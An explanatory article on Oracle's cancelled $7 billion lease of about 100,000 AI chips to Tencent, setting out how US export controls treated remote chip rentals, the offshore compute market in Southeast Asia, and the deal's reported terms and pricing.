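# Oracle's cancelled $7 billion AI chip lease to Tencent (2026)

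## How US chip controls worked and why renting abroad stayed legal

In 2026 Oracle, a US software and cloud company, agreed to rent about 100,000 advanced AI chips to Tencent, the Chinese company that runs the messaging app WeChat. The chips were to be housed in Oracle's data centres in Southeast Asia, and the five-year contract was worth an estimated $7 billion. On 4 November 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Oracle had cancelled the deal after US officials raised concerns, and less than two weeks later the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences for large rentals of this kind.

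By then the United States had spent four years restricting the sale of such chips to China through export controls, which require a government licence before certain goods, software or technology may go to certain countries, companies or uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues and enforces these rules, called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR mostly control where a chip goes and who receives it. A leased chip stays with its owner, which is the main reason a Chinese company could rent abroad what it could not freely buy.

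### What the customer of a chip lease receives

The chips are processors built to do the huge number of multiplications needed to train an AI model and then to run it (inference). Data centres put several chips in each server and connect the servers with fast links so that thousands of chips can work on one job.

Under a lease, the cloud provider buys and owns the chips, and it houses, powers, cools and repairs them. The customer pays for remote access, which means using the chips over a network. Its engineers, who may be in Shenzhen, log in, upload data and code, start a job and download the results. If the job was a training run, the result is the model's weights, a file of numbers that the customer can copy to China and run on whatever hardware it has there. The customer can therefore bring a trained model into China without the chips entering the country.

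In *Oracle reportedly lands $7B GPU deal for Tencent*, Patrizio (2026) described an emerging problem for US policy: the restrictions mainly target the shipment and transfer of hardware, but a customer can rent computing capacity outside its own country.

### What counts as an export

The EAR apply to an "item", such as a chip or a server, when it is exported, reexported or transferred in-country. An export sends the item out of the United States, as when a distributor ships a server from California to Malaysia. A reexport sends it from one foreign country to another, such as from Malaysia to China. A transfer (in-country) keeps it inside one foreign country but changes its end use or end user, as when the server is sold to a second Malaysian company. Another provision, the foreign direct product rule, extends the EAR to advanced chips made abroad with US technology, so the rules cover Nvidia's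 chips even though they are made in Taiwan.

On the ordinary reading, none of the three events takes place when a customer logs in to a server. BIS took this view in a January 2009 advisory opinion on grid and cloud computing, concluding that a provider of computing capacity ships nothing to the user, so the service falls outside the EAR. The opinion long predates large language models, but the cloud industry kept relying on it.

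The legal argument for the lease is weakest on in-country transfer, because giving Tencent exclusive use of 100,000 chips for five years could be seen as changing the end user. The EAR describe an end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the item. Tencent would have used the chips, but Oracle would have received them and continued to possess and operate them. Most practitioners therefore thought that Oracle remained the end user and Tencent was buying a service. That reading is reasonable, though an official looking at a contract of this size might understandably find it strained.

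Renting out computing power was also never entirely outside the EAR. End-use controls restrict items based on what they will be used for, wherever they are sent, and cover weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence, among other things. Other rules restrict what US citizens and companies may do to support such uses, even when no item moves. A provider that knew its customer was designing missiles on rented chips could not rely on the 2009 opinion.

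### Which chips, and whose headquarters

BIS decides which chips are "advanced" mainly by their total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation (the number of binary digits in each number being processed).

Nvidia's H200 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, at about 1,979 trillion operations per second, and 1,979 × 8 also gives roughly 15,800. Multiplying by bit length keeps a chip from looking twice as powerful merely because it is working with less precise numbers. The main control threshold is a TPP of 4,800, with lower thresholds for chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area. The H200's TPP is more than three times the main threshold.

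The controls also depend on where the chip is going. Country Group D:5 is the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. For these purposes China includes Hong Kong, as the law firm Morrison Foerster points out in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Macau is not on the list, so the phrase "Country Group D:5 or Macau" recurs throughout the regulations.

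The EAR also apply a headquarters test, which requires a licence when the recipient or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, even if the chips are going somewhere else. If the rule depended only on destination, a Chinese company such as Tencent could avoid it by setting up a subsidiary in Singapore and having the chips delivered there.

In a lease like Oracle's, the chips go to a data centre in, say, Malaysia, where exports did not need a licence on the basis of destination until November 2026. Oracle receives the chips and is headquartered in the United States, so the headquarters test does not apply either. Tencent then logs in remotely, which is not an export, a reexport or (on the ordinary reading) a transfer. Tencent would have needed a licence to put the same chips into its own building next door, and BIS would have presumed against granting one.

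### The rules from 2022 to 2025

BIS released the first controls on 7 October 2022. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) later summarised them as covering advanced computing chips, computers containing those chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. Exporting a chip to China required a licence if both its processing power and the speed of its links to other chips reached set thresholds. Nvidia responded with the A800 and the H800, versions of its chips with slower links for the Chinese market.

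The 2023 extension covered those products by dropping the link-speed test. It kept the licence requirement for all of China (National Law Review, 2023) and took effect on 16 November 2023. It also extended the requirement to more countries, many of them in the Middle East and Central Asia, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated. These changes made chips harder to buy but left renting legal. Renting arguably became more attractive, because a Chinese company now needed a licence to equip its own data centre abroad but could still rent chips in one owned by a foreign company.

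In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have set up a tiered licensing system for advanced chips worldwide and controlled the weights of certain AI models. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. This would have been a large change for Southeast Asia, since even chips bound for a US company's data centre in Malaysia would have needed some form of authorisation, giving the government a chance to ask who would use them.

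On 13 May 2025, two days before the deadline, BIS announced that it intended to rescind the rule. The law firm Reed Smith reported in *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, had told the bureau not to enforce it in the meantime. BIS promised a replacement but did not say what would be in it. The old rule stayed on the books, unenforced, for eighteen months, until the remote access rule of November 2026 formally removed it. According to Morrison Foerster, it was unclear during this period which parts of the rule still applied, because some had only restated earlier BIS guidance.

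### What BIS told cloud providers in May 2025

On the day BIS announced it was abandoning the AI Diffusion Rule, it also published the two-page *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which dealt directly with cloud companies training models for Chinese customers. BIS presented the statement as an update to its earlier advisory opinions. It was the starting point for judging whether a lease to Tencent was lawful.

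BIS found that access to advanced chips for training AI models "has the potential to enable" military-intelligence uses and weapons of mass destruction in D:5 countries and Macau. It said three activities "may trigger" a licence requirement. The first was exporting, reexporting or transferring chips to a cloud provider while knowing that the provider would use them to train models for or on behalf of a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. The second was a change in the end use or end user of chips that a provider already had, knowing that they would be used to train models for such a company. The third was a US person giving any support to that kind of training, or performing any contract or service for it.

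Under those items, a licence may be required only when there is "knowledge" that the AI model *will be used* for weapons of mass destruction or for a military-intelligence purpose or user. Without that condition, the items would seem to cover almost any large lease to a Chinese AI company. Knowing that the customer is Chinese and wants to train a model is not enough. In the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and BIS warned that companies may not "self-blind", so a provider could not simply avoid asking. But a provider that asked, and was credibly told the model was for chatbots and advertising, had no clear duty to apply for a licence.

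The statement was guidance on existing controls, not a new regulation. It did not cap the number of chips a Chinese customer could rent or create a general licence requirement for commercial training. It addressed training, so a Chinese company that rented chips only for inference, to answer its existing users' queries, was not doing anything it listed.

BIS did warn that foreign parties could be added to the Entity List (its list of foreign parties that need a licence to receive controlled goods) if they trained models for Chinese companies and those models could support weapons or military-intelligence uses, "even where no violation of the EAR occurs". For a data centre operator in Malaysia, whose business depends on buying the next generation of Nvidia chips, that might well be worse than a fine. The threat had less direct force for Oracle because it applied to foreign parties, although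 Oracle had other reasons to care what the Commerce Department thought of it.

Renting chips abroad for ordinary commercial work was probably legal. When BIS wrote its remote access rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), it called the measure a new control and "a logical extension of existing controls", which suggests that the existing controls did not already cover remote access. But BIS also made claims in the rule about the legal status of earlier data centre projects that had served Chinese companies remotely, and Morrison Foerster calls those claims significant but contestable.

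BIS's wording leaves room for argument. Its January 2026 licensing rule described exports *to* an entity headquartered in China, while the November 2026 preamble described the same existing requirement as covering exports *for* such entities. The difference may just be loose drafting, but it could matter here because chips delivered to Oracle's data centre go to Oracle and are arguably for Tencent.

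### Attempts to close the gap by statute

Members of Congress said existing law did not cover remote access. Mike Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, argued in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items". His Remote Access Security Act, introduced on 7 April 2025, would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its main powers. According to Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* page, the bill's definition of remote access covers a foreign person's access to an item under US jurisdiction through a network connection, including the internet.

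The bill would have given the Commerce Department explicit authority to regulate remote access alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and left the department to decide how to use it. The bill itself would not have banned a lease like Oracle's, so even if it had become law in the spring of 2026, the Tencent contract could have gone ahead until BIS wrote a rule under it.

The House of Representatives supported the bill almost unanimously. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51 to 0 on 9 April 2025, two days after it was introduced, according to FastDemocracy's *Remote Access Security Act* page. The full House took it up on 12 January 2026 under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). It passed 369 to 22, with 39 members not voting.

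The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs, where it stalled. PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* page lists it as still in committee. WTFVote's *Remote Access Security Act* page records that Senator David McCormick of Pennsylvania introduced a companion bill on 17 December 2025 and that it went to the same committee. That bill also got no further than referral.

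On 26 June 2026 Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, introduced a second, much milder bill, the Cloud Security Act. According to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), it would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Voluntary reporting would not have stopped the practice Gottheimer complained of, adversaries "simply renting what they can't buy". BIS acted in November without either bill. It put the licence requirement on the chips going into a data centre, which it already had the power to regulate, and made the requirement depend on who would use the data centre remotely.

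### What Nvidia could sell to China in autumn 2026

The limits on what Tencent could buy help explain its interest in renting. On paper, it could buy more than in previous years. President Donald Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to approved Chinese customers, and on 15 January 2026 BIS put the policy into effect with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Until then, BIS had refused such licences by default. Now it would consider each application on its merits if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both conditions, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell data centre chips do not. The B200, for example, has a TPP of about 36,000.

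The conditions capped total shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what its maker had shipped to customers in the United States. An independent US laboratory had to test the chips before they left the country, and the exporter had to show that American buyers would not wait longer as a result. Applicants also had to list any remote users who were located in China or seven other places, or whose parent company was. BIS was therefore already asking about remote access in January 2026, at least for chips going to China itself.

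The relaxation applied only to exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centres anywhere else. Tencent could therefore hope for a licence to install H200s in Shenzhen but not in Singapore, and renting was the practical way for it to use advanced chips outside China.

Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Tencent, Alibaba and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Beijing then became the obstacle, because it wanted to reduce China's dependence on US technology. Tom's Hardware, citing the *Financial Times*, reported in *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* (2026) that every purchase needed approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency. The first sizeable deliveries came only in the summer, when ByteDance and Tencent received roughly 10,000 H200s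 each. Their US licences reportedly allowed up to 100,000 each, but Chinese regulators wanted most of those chips kept off the mainland and pointed buyers towards Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run so many.

By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so American rules were no longer keeping these chips from their buyers. The resulting shortage showed in prices on mainland China's unofficial market, where, according to the same report, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (over $800,000) by the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier.

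Beijing's policy was closer to rationing than to a ban. In July, officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy a limited number of chips for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, while using Chinese processors for inference where possible. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. But on 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without giving a reason that the company was no longer shipping them and had no current plans to resume, as AsiaOne reported in *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

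That left the RTX Pro 5500, a less powerful graphics card that complies with the US limits. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of them, with a combined list price above $35 billion, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Here the problem was supply. Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* that Nvidia might fill only 5% to 10% of the orders, and a later Tom's Hardware report, *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order*, put the share at 1%.

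Tencent had about 10,000 H200s on the mainland. It was allowed to buy more, but the Chinese government would not let it import them, and it was waiting in a very long queue for a weaker card. Oracle's contract offered Tencent ten times as many advanced chips as it had managed to import, and required no import approval from Beijing.

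## How Chinese companies came to rent chips abroad, 2023 to summer 2026

Chinese companies first rented restricted chips as a stopgap. In early 2023, a few months after the first US controls, employees of iFlytek told the *Financial Times* that the company was renting Nvidia A100s, which it could not buy. The United States had sanctioned iFlytek, a maker of voice-recognition software, in 2019. The employees said training on other companies' clusters was expensive but workable, according to *Media*, ForkLog's summary of the report.

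Some early rentals were of chips inside the United States, so no export took place. Gardizy reported in *China's Nvidia Loophole* that US rules did not stop Chinese firms from renting Nvidia chips for use there. ByteDance was renting from Oracle in this way, and the state-owned carrier China Telecom had sought a similar arrangement with other providers, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Chinese companies exploiting sanctions loophole by accessing GPUs in the US*. Google and Microsoft were also offering Chinese customers, including start-ups, Nvidia servers in data centres outside China, as Osawa and Holmes reported in *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips*.

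Washington made renting more attractive in April 2025, when it restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had been free to sell in China until then. That November, the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest large language models in Southeast Asia. TechSpot's summary of the report described a steady move offshore since April, to countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. The newspaper cited two people with direct knowledge of the matter, and Reuters could not immediately confirm the story (Tanna, 2025, *Top Chinese Firms Train AI Overseas to Access Nvidia Chips*).

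Companies could then split the work between countries. They trained models on Nvidia chips abroad and ran them in China on domestic chips such as Huawei's, according to The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026). A company that does this depends on foreign data centres for its most demanding jobs, even if most of its chips are in China.

By May 2026 Chinese customers had reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity in contracts of five to seven years, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank. Nvidia releases a new generation of chips every year or two, so contracts this long do not look like a stopgap.

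### Why Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia

Chips bound for much of the Middle East and Central Asia had needed a licence since 2023, which narrowed the choice of sites. Chips for Malaysia, Singapore or Indonesia still needed none. The same was true of Norway and Japan, where some Chinese tenants ended up, so the lack of a licence requirement does not by itself explain why so much of the building took place around Singapore.

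Singapore was the region's data centre hub, but it has little spare land and temporarily banned new data centres. Builders moved to Johor, the Malaysian state across the border. Azmi, writing in the *South China Morning Post*, attributed Johor's appeal to cheap land, low building costs, tax breaks and its closeness to Singapore. According to *Malaysia's Data Center Boom*, Johor also had available energy and water, and Malaysia was on good terms with both Washington and Beijing.

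Johor had no data centres in 2020, according to Nikkei Asia's *Malaysia's data center boom*. Sedenak Tech Park, where ByteDance and Oracle were building by 2024, had been a textile complex. Fortune (2025) reported that one operator, Princeton Digital Group, was opening the first phase of a 150-megawatt campus in Johor and planning a 200-megawatt campus nearby. The boom soon strained the state's power and water supplies.

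Some of the building spread to Batam, an Indonesian island a short ferry ride from Singapore. Oracle arranged to become the sole tenant of a site there with room for at least 120 megawatts, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle Said to Advance Indonesia Cloud Services Plan* (2025). DayOne, a Singapore-based operator whose largest customer was ByteDance, owned the site. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the world's AI chips, put the site at 72 megawatts in July 2026 (*Oracle Batam*).

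Distance from China was less of a problem than one might expect, because the heaviest traffic in a training run passes between chips in the same building and comparatively little goes to or from the customer. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud* lists delays across borders, limited allocations, queues and less freedom to customise the system as drawbacks of renting.

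### ByteDance

ByteDance's arrangement with Oracle in Malaysia was probably the most important of these leases, though its size is poorly known. In *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball (2025) argued that investors had underrated ByteDance's part in Oracle's growth. They also argued that the partnership set off Johor's rise to become the world's second-largest AI hub and was already expanding into other countries. They write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm with its own model of the data centre market, so their account is an informed outside estimate, not a disclosure by either company.

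ByteDance is also the main tenant of a Bridge Data Centres site in Sedenak, and Malaysia's trade minister said the company intended to invest another RM1.5 billion ($317 million) in its data centres in the country, according to Data Center Dynamics' *TikTok owner ByteDance to expand Malaysia data center footprint*. But under the headquarters test, ByteDance could not buy restricted chips for these sites without a licence, so someone else had to own the chips.

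Aolani Cloud offered to be that owner. Aolani is a Southeast Asian neocloud, a company that mainly rents out AI computing capacity. It had been leasing servers with Nvidia's H100 chips to ByteDance in Malaysia since February 2025, according to The Decoder's *ByteDance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. In March 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported a much larger plan for about 500 Nvidia systems containing roughly 36,000 B200s. The hardware could cost more than $2.5 billion, according to The Standard's *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports*. Aolani said at the time that it was operating about $100 million of hardware, so it had yet to install most of the 36,000 chips.

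ByteDance was also in talks about more than 7,000 B200s in Indonesia, DigitalToday reported. Unnamed sources told The Information, a technology news site, that ByteDance planned to spend up to $7 billion in total on access to Nvidia chips in 2025, according to Data Center Dynamics.

The evidence for ByteDance's contract with Nscale, a British neocloud, is firmer because Nscale applied to list its shares in New York and had to file documents with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Nscale reported revenue of $33.0 million for 2025. The *Financial Times* found that nearly three quarters of it came from Spring (SG) Pte. Ltd., a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore. Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, gave the share as 73%, or about $24 million.

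Nscale did not name this customer in its prospectus, but Spring's name appears in an exhibit to an earlier draft filing, as Dina (2026) explained in *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO*. The exhibit is a $105 million loan agreement, first signed in June 2025, to finance 2,304 B200s at Glomfjord in Norway, and it lists a cloud services contract with Spring. The link between Spring and ByteDance comes from the newspaper's reporting, not from the exhibit.

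The 73% share looks large mainly because Nscale was still small. Nscale had hoped for a far bigger contract. In a 2025 document it indicated that it would offer ByteDance 27,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips in Norway, according to The Edge Singapore. The Glomfjord loan covered less than a tenth as many chips. Reports valued the proposed contract at $2 billion, but ByteDance said that figure "significantly overstates the scale of any possible cooperation".

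Nscale's Chinese business grew later. On 1 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Nscale's leases with Chinese companies totalled about $3 billion. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) attributes the figure to unnamed sources. ByteDance was leasing capacity in Iceland and Norway, and Tencent planned to use about 6,000 GB300 chips in Indonesia, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026). Nscale had also discussed a lease with Alibaba.

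### Alibaba and Tencent

Much less is public about Alibaba. Documents seen by Bloomberg indicate that it uses Nvidia chips in Malaysia through Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that the US government is investigating for possible diversion of chips. Alibaba deals with Megaspeed through a Singaporean shell company controlled by a Cayman Islands entity that Alibaba ultimately owns, according to The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* (2026). Alibaba and Tencent had also talked to Nvidia about setting up data centres in the United States, but it is not publicly established that Alibaba leases advanced chips from any American provider.

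Tencent's largest known lease before the Oracle contract was for chips in Japan and Australia from Datasection, a Tokyo company that had moved from marketing services into AI data centres only a year earlier. In December 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Datasection had won contracts worth more than $1.2 billion from one large customer, for a significant portion of its 15,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. According to Wccftech's *China's Tencent gains access to Nvidia Blackwell AI chips*, people familiar with the matter identified the customer as Tencent, which dealt with Datasection through a third party. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Blackwell chips reach China's Tencent via Japanese cloud service* reported that Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, would neither confirm nor deny this.

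DIGITIMES reported that Datasection was buying 5,000 B200s and, for a cluster in Sydney, 10,000 of the newer B300s. Benzinga (2025) placed the B200s near Osaka. Later accounts have simplified Tencent's deal with Datasection. The Carnegie Endowment, for instance, describes it as access to 15,000 B200s. That number matches the total of both purchases, so it looks like Datasection's whole fleet, of which Tencent had a large part.

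The Oracle contract covered more than six times as many chips as Datasection owned. It was Tencent's largest overseas lease with a US cloud provider, according to *Tencent leases 100,000 Oracle AI chips abroad in a $7bn deal* (Dina, 2026).

### Who had to check the final user

Several companies stand between Nvidia and a Chinese tenant. In the Aolani plan, Nvidia supplies the chips, Aivres assembles them into servers, and Aolani buys the servers and rents remote access to ByteDance. The cloud provider may also own the data centre, or it may rent space from a specialist, as Oracle does from DayOne in Batam. Another intermediary may stand between the provider and the tenant, as in Tencent's deal with Datasection.

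Under export law, most of the checking fell to whoever shipped the servers, at the start of this chain. The shipper had to check the destination and the recipient, and could not ignore signs that the buyer meant to send the servers on to China. In practice, Nvidia and the server makers screened the cloud provider. Nvidia told Wccftech (*NVIDIA's Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China's ByteDance*) that its field operations, finance and compliance teams clear every cloud partner before the partner can receive Nvidia products, whether directly or through a server maker.

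The cloud provider was best placed to know the tenant, but its duties towards that tenant were narrow, mainly to watch for weapons and military-intelligence uses. Aolani said it complied with all export rules. It also said its customers neither owned the chips nor had any claim over them, which was what mattered legally. A data centre owner that supplied only space, power and cooling usually had nothing to check under the EAR, because it neither shipped nor received the chips.

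No company involved in renting out chips in Southeast Asia had to tell BIS who the tenant was, and the tenant did not need permission. Spring would have needed a licence to buy a single B200 for its own use in Singapore, but it could rent 2,304 of them in Norway without a licence.

### Renting and smuggling

Renting chips abroad is different from smuggling them, though news reports often treat the two as one story, partly because Malaysia is a centre for both. A smuggler moves the hardware into China without the licence that US law requires, often after telling the seller that the chips will stay somewhere else. In a rental, the chips stay where the seller expected. Before November 2026, a provider could lawfully let ByteDance train a commercial model on servers in Johor, but shipping those servers to Shenzhen without a licence is illegal.

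Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of all the computing power in China. An H100-equivalent measures a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers relative to that of Nvidia's H100. Indictments and investigative reporting pointed to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents diverted or missing, and the estimate also allows for undetected cases.

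Trade statistics point the same way. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, but a gap of over $3 billion is hard to explain by differences in record-keeping alone.

US officials, too, have sometimes mixed up chip smuggling and renting chips abroad. After the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, a senior White House official accused it both of obtaining Nvidia hardware illegally and of using chips remotely through a party in Thailand. The first would break US law, but using chips remotely for ordinary commercial training did not. A few days later BIS's enforcement arm began reviewing both practices, The Next Web reported. The review used separate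 lists for the countries where smugglers operated and the countries where Chinese firms rented chips.

### How much computing power was abroad

The leases with reported chip numbers provide a fairly modest amount of computing power. A B200 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents, and the table uses the same factor for the other Blackwell chips.

| Tenant and provider | Place | Chips | Reported value | H100-equivalents | Source |
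|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, Aolani | Malaysia | 36,000 B200s (planned) | over $2.5 billion (hardware) | 82,000 | The Standard |
| Tencent, Datasection | Japan and Australia | much of 15,000 B200s and B300s | over $1.2 billion (contracts) | up to 34,000 | Wccftech |
| Tencent, Nscale | Indonesia | 6,000 GB300s (planned) | part of about $3 billion | 14,000 | EconoTimes |
| ByteDance, Nscale | Norway | 2,304 B200s | about $24 million (2025 revenue) | 5,000 | Dina |

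These four total about 135,000 H100-equivalents, much of which was not yet running when the reports appeared. The total excludes ByteDance's use of Oracle, which may well be larger than all four combined.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies could be using through US cloud providers. It starts from Epoch AI's figure that the main US providers hold about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022, then allows for what American AI labs rent. The top of the range is the most that might be available to Chinese companies, not an estimate of what they use. It concludes that nobody outside the providers knows the real number.

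ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, has published two estimates of the total computing power available to Chinese companies, both under the title *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. One analyst added up the supply, including an allowance for Western cloud services, and reached about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. Another worked from demand, estimating how much China's AI industry would need, and reached about 2.8 million. The two did not compare numbers until they had finished, so the agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the second analyst called the demand method guesswork and warned that both could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

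If the total is near 2.7 million, Chinese companies cannot be renting close to 9 million. The low figure of 670,000 would be about a quarter of the total. That rough share is plausible, but it combines estimates by different people using different methods, and rentals from non-American providers such as Datasection would add to it. Counts of the chips that Chinese companies own don't help, because they leave out capacity rented abroad, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* acknowledges for its own figures.

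Offshore capacity was also growing too quickly for any estimate to stay current. In April 2026 Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* put DayOne's Nusajaya campus in Johor at 282,000 H100-equivalents. By October Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* put it at 584,000, with 473 megawatts of power for the computers. Epoch AI derives these numbers from satellite and drone images, company disclosures and a model of how much power the cooling equipment can support. This method cannot identify the users, and Epoch AI lists the owner of the chips as unknown. But ByteDance is DayOne's largest customer, and if it uses half of the campus, the site gives it about twice as much computing power as all the leases in the table combined.

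## What Oracle and Tencent agreed

Almost everything public about the contract's terms comes from one *Financial Times* report, published on 1 October 2026 (30 September in the United States), which cited two people familiar with the matter. Reuters said in *China’s Tencent leases 100,000 chips from Oracle to accelerate AI push* (2026) that it could not immediately verify the report. Neither company ever confirmed the contract.

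According to Dina's account of the report, Tencent signed the contract in 2026. It was to give Tencent the use of about 100,000 advanced chips in several Oracle data centres in Southeast Asia for five years. The price was about $7 billion, of which Tencent was paying about 30%, or $2.1 billion, up front. Patrizio added that Tencent would pay the remaining $4.9 billion over the five years, which comes to $980 million a year if the instalments were equal. Under the rules at the time, Oracle needed no licence to rent out chips abroad for ordinary commercial work.

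In summaries of the report, Dina calls the contract Tencent's largest overseas lease with a US cloud provider, while the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026) calls it Tencent's largest overseas lease of any kind. Both may well be right, since none of Tencent's other known leases is nearly as large.

According to InfoQuest, the *Financial Times* also reported that the rent had affected Tencent's free cash flow in the second quarter. If so, Tencent had signed the contract and paid at least part of the advance by 30 June, three months before the story came out.

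### What the companies did not disclose

Neither company named the chips. Most coverage assumed they were Nvidia's, but Patrizio pointed out that Oracle also rents out chips made by Nvidia's competitor AMD. Oracle also offers several Nvidia models. Thunder Compute's *Oracle Cloud (OCI) GPU Pricing 2026* lists the A100, which dates from 2020, as well as the H100, the H200 and the B200.

The *Financial Times* described the chips as unavailable in China. That description best fits Nvidia's Blackwell generation, because BIS would not license Blackwell data centre chips for China. It could also fit the H200, which had US approval but had reached China only in small numbers.

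The computing power Tencent would have received depends heavily on the chip model. A lease of 100,000 H200s would provide about 100,000 H100-equivalents, somewhat less than the combined total of the four smaller ByteDance and Tencent leases with reported chip numbers. The same number of B200s would provide about 230,000, or 70% more than that total.

The companies did not name the sites either. Oracle had capacity in Johor and was the sole tenant of DayOne's data centre in Batam, but no public evidence ties Tencent's chips to either place. The electricity required suggests that Oracle would have needed more than one site. Running 100,000 B200s would take about 186 megawatts at the ratio of computing power to electricity that Epoch AI estimates for DayOne's Nusajaya campus. That is more than two and a half times Epoch AI's July 2026 estimate for Batam.

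It is also unclear whether Tencent ever used any of the chips. Dina wrote that they "sit in" Oracle's data centres, which suggests Oracle had already installed them, while InfoQuest wrote that Tencent *will* rent them. Both were summarizing the same article, so the difference in tense is weak evidence either way. Neither company published a delivery schedule. The contract's terms on early termination and refunds, which would matter a great deal to a customer that had paid $2.1 billion in advance, are not public.

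### The price per chip-hour

Cloud providers usually quote the price of an AI chip by the hour. There are 43,800 hours in five years, so 100,000 chips running the whole time would supply 4.38 billion chip-hours:

$7 billion ÷ 4.38 billion chip-hours ≈ $1.60 per chip-hour

The price works out to about $14,000 per chip per year, or $1.60 per chip per hour. The hourly rate is approximate because the price and the number of chips are both round figures. If the actual price was between $6.5 billion and $7.5 billion and the number of chips was between 90,000 and 110,000, the rate could be anywhere from $1.35 to $1.90 per hour.

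The advance adds a little to the lease's real price, because Tencent gave up the use of $2.1 billion for years. At an assumed interest rate of 8%, with the rest paid in equal instalments, the terms are equivalent to paying about $1.70 per chip-hour as the hours go by. The delivery schedule could raise the price more. If the five years began at once for all the chips, but Oracle brought them online evenly over the first two years, Tencent would get only four years' worth of chip-hours for its $7 billion, at $2.00 each.

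Even $2.00 an hour looks cheap for autumn 2026. *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion* (Downing, 2026) put the hourly cost at 43% below standard rates for an H100, which was by then a four-year-old design. That implies a standard rate of about $2.80.

For another comparison, Tencent's earlier lease from Datasection was for three years, with optional extensions, according to Benzinga. Wccftech reported its value as $1.2 billion, which would be about $3.04 per chip-hour if it covered all 15,000 of Datasection's Blackwell chips for three years. Tencent had fewer chips, so the real price was probably higher, unless the $1.2 billion also includes the extensions.

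Oracle's list price is much higher still, at $10.75 per hour for an H100 rented on demand, according to Thunder Compute, an Oracle competitor. But an on-demand customer can leave at any time, and a company renting 100,000 chips for five years would expect to pay far less. Sun (2025) described reports that Oracle and other cloud providers had offered big discounts to win very large AI contracts.

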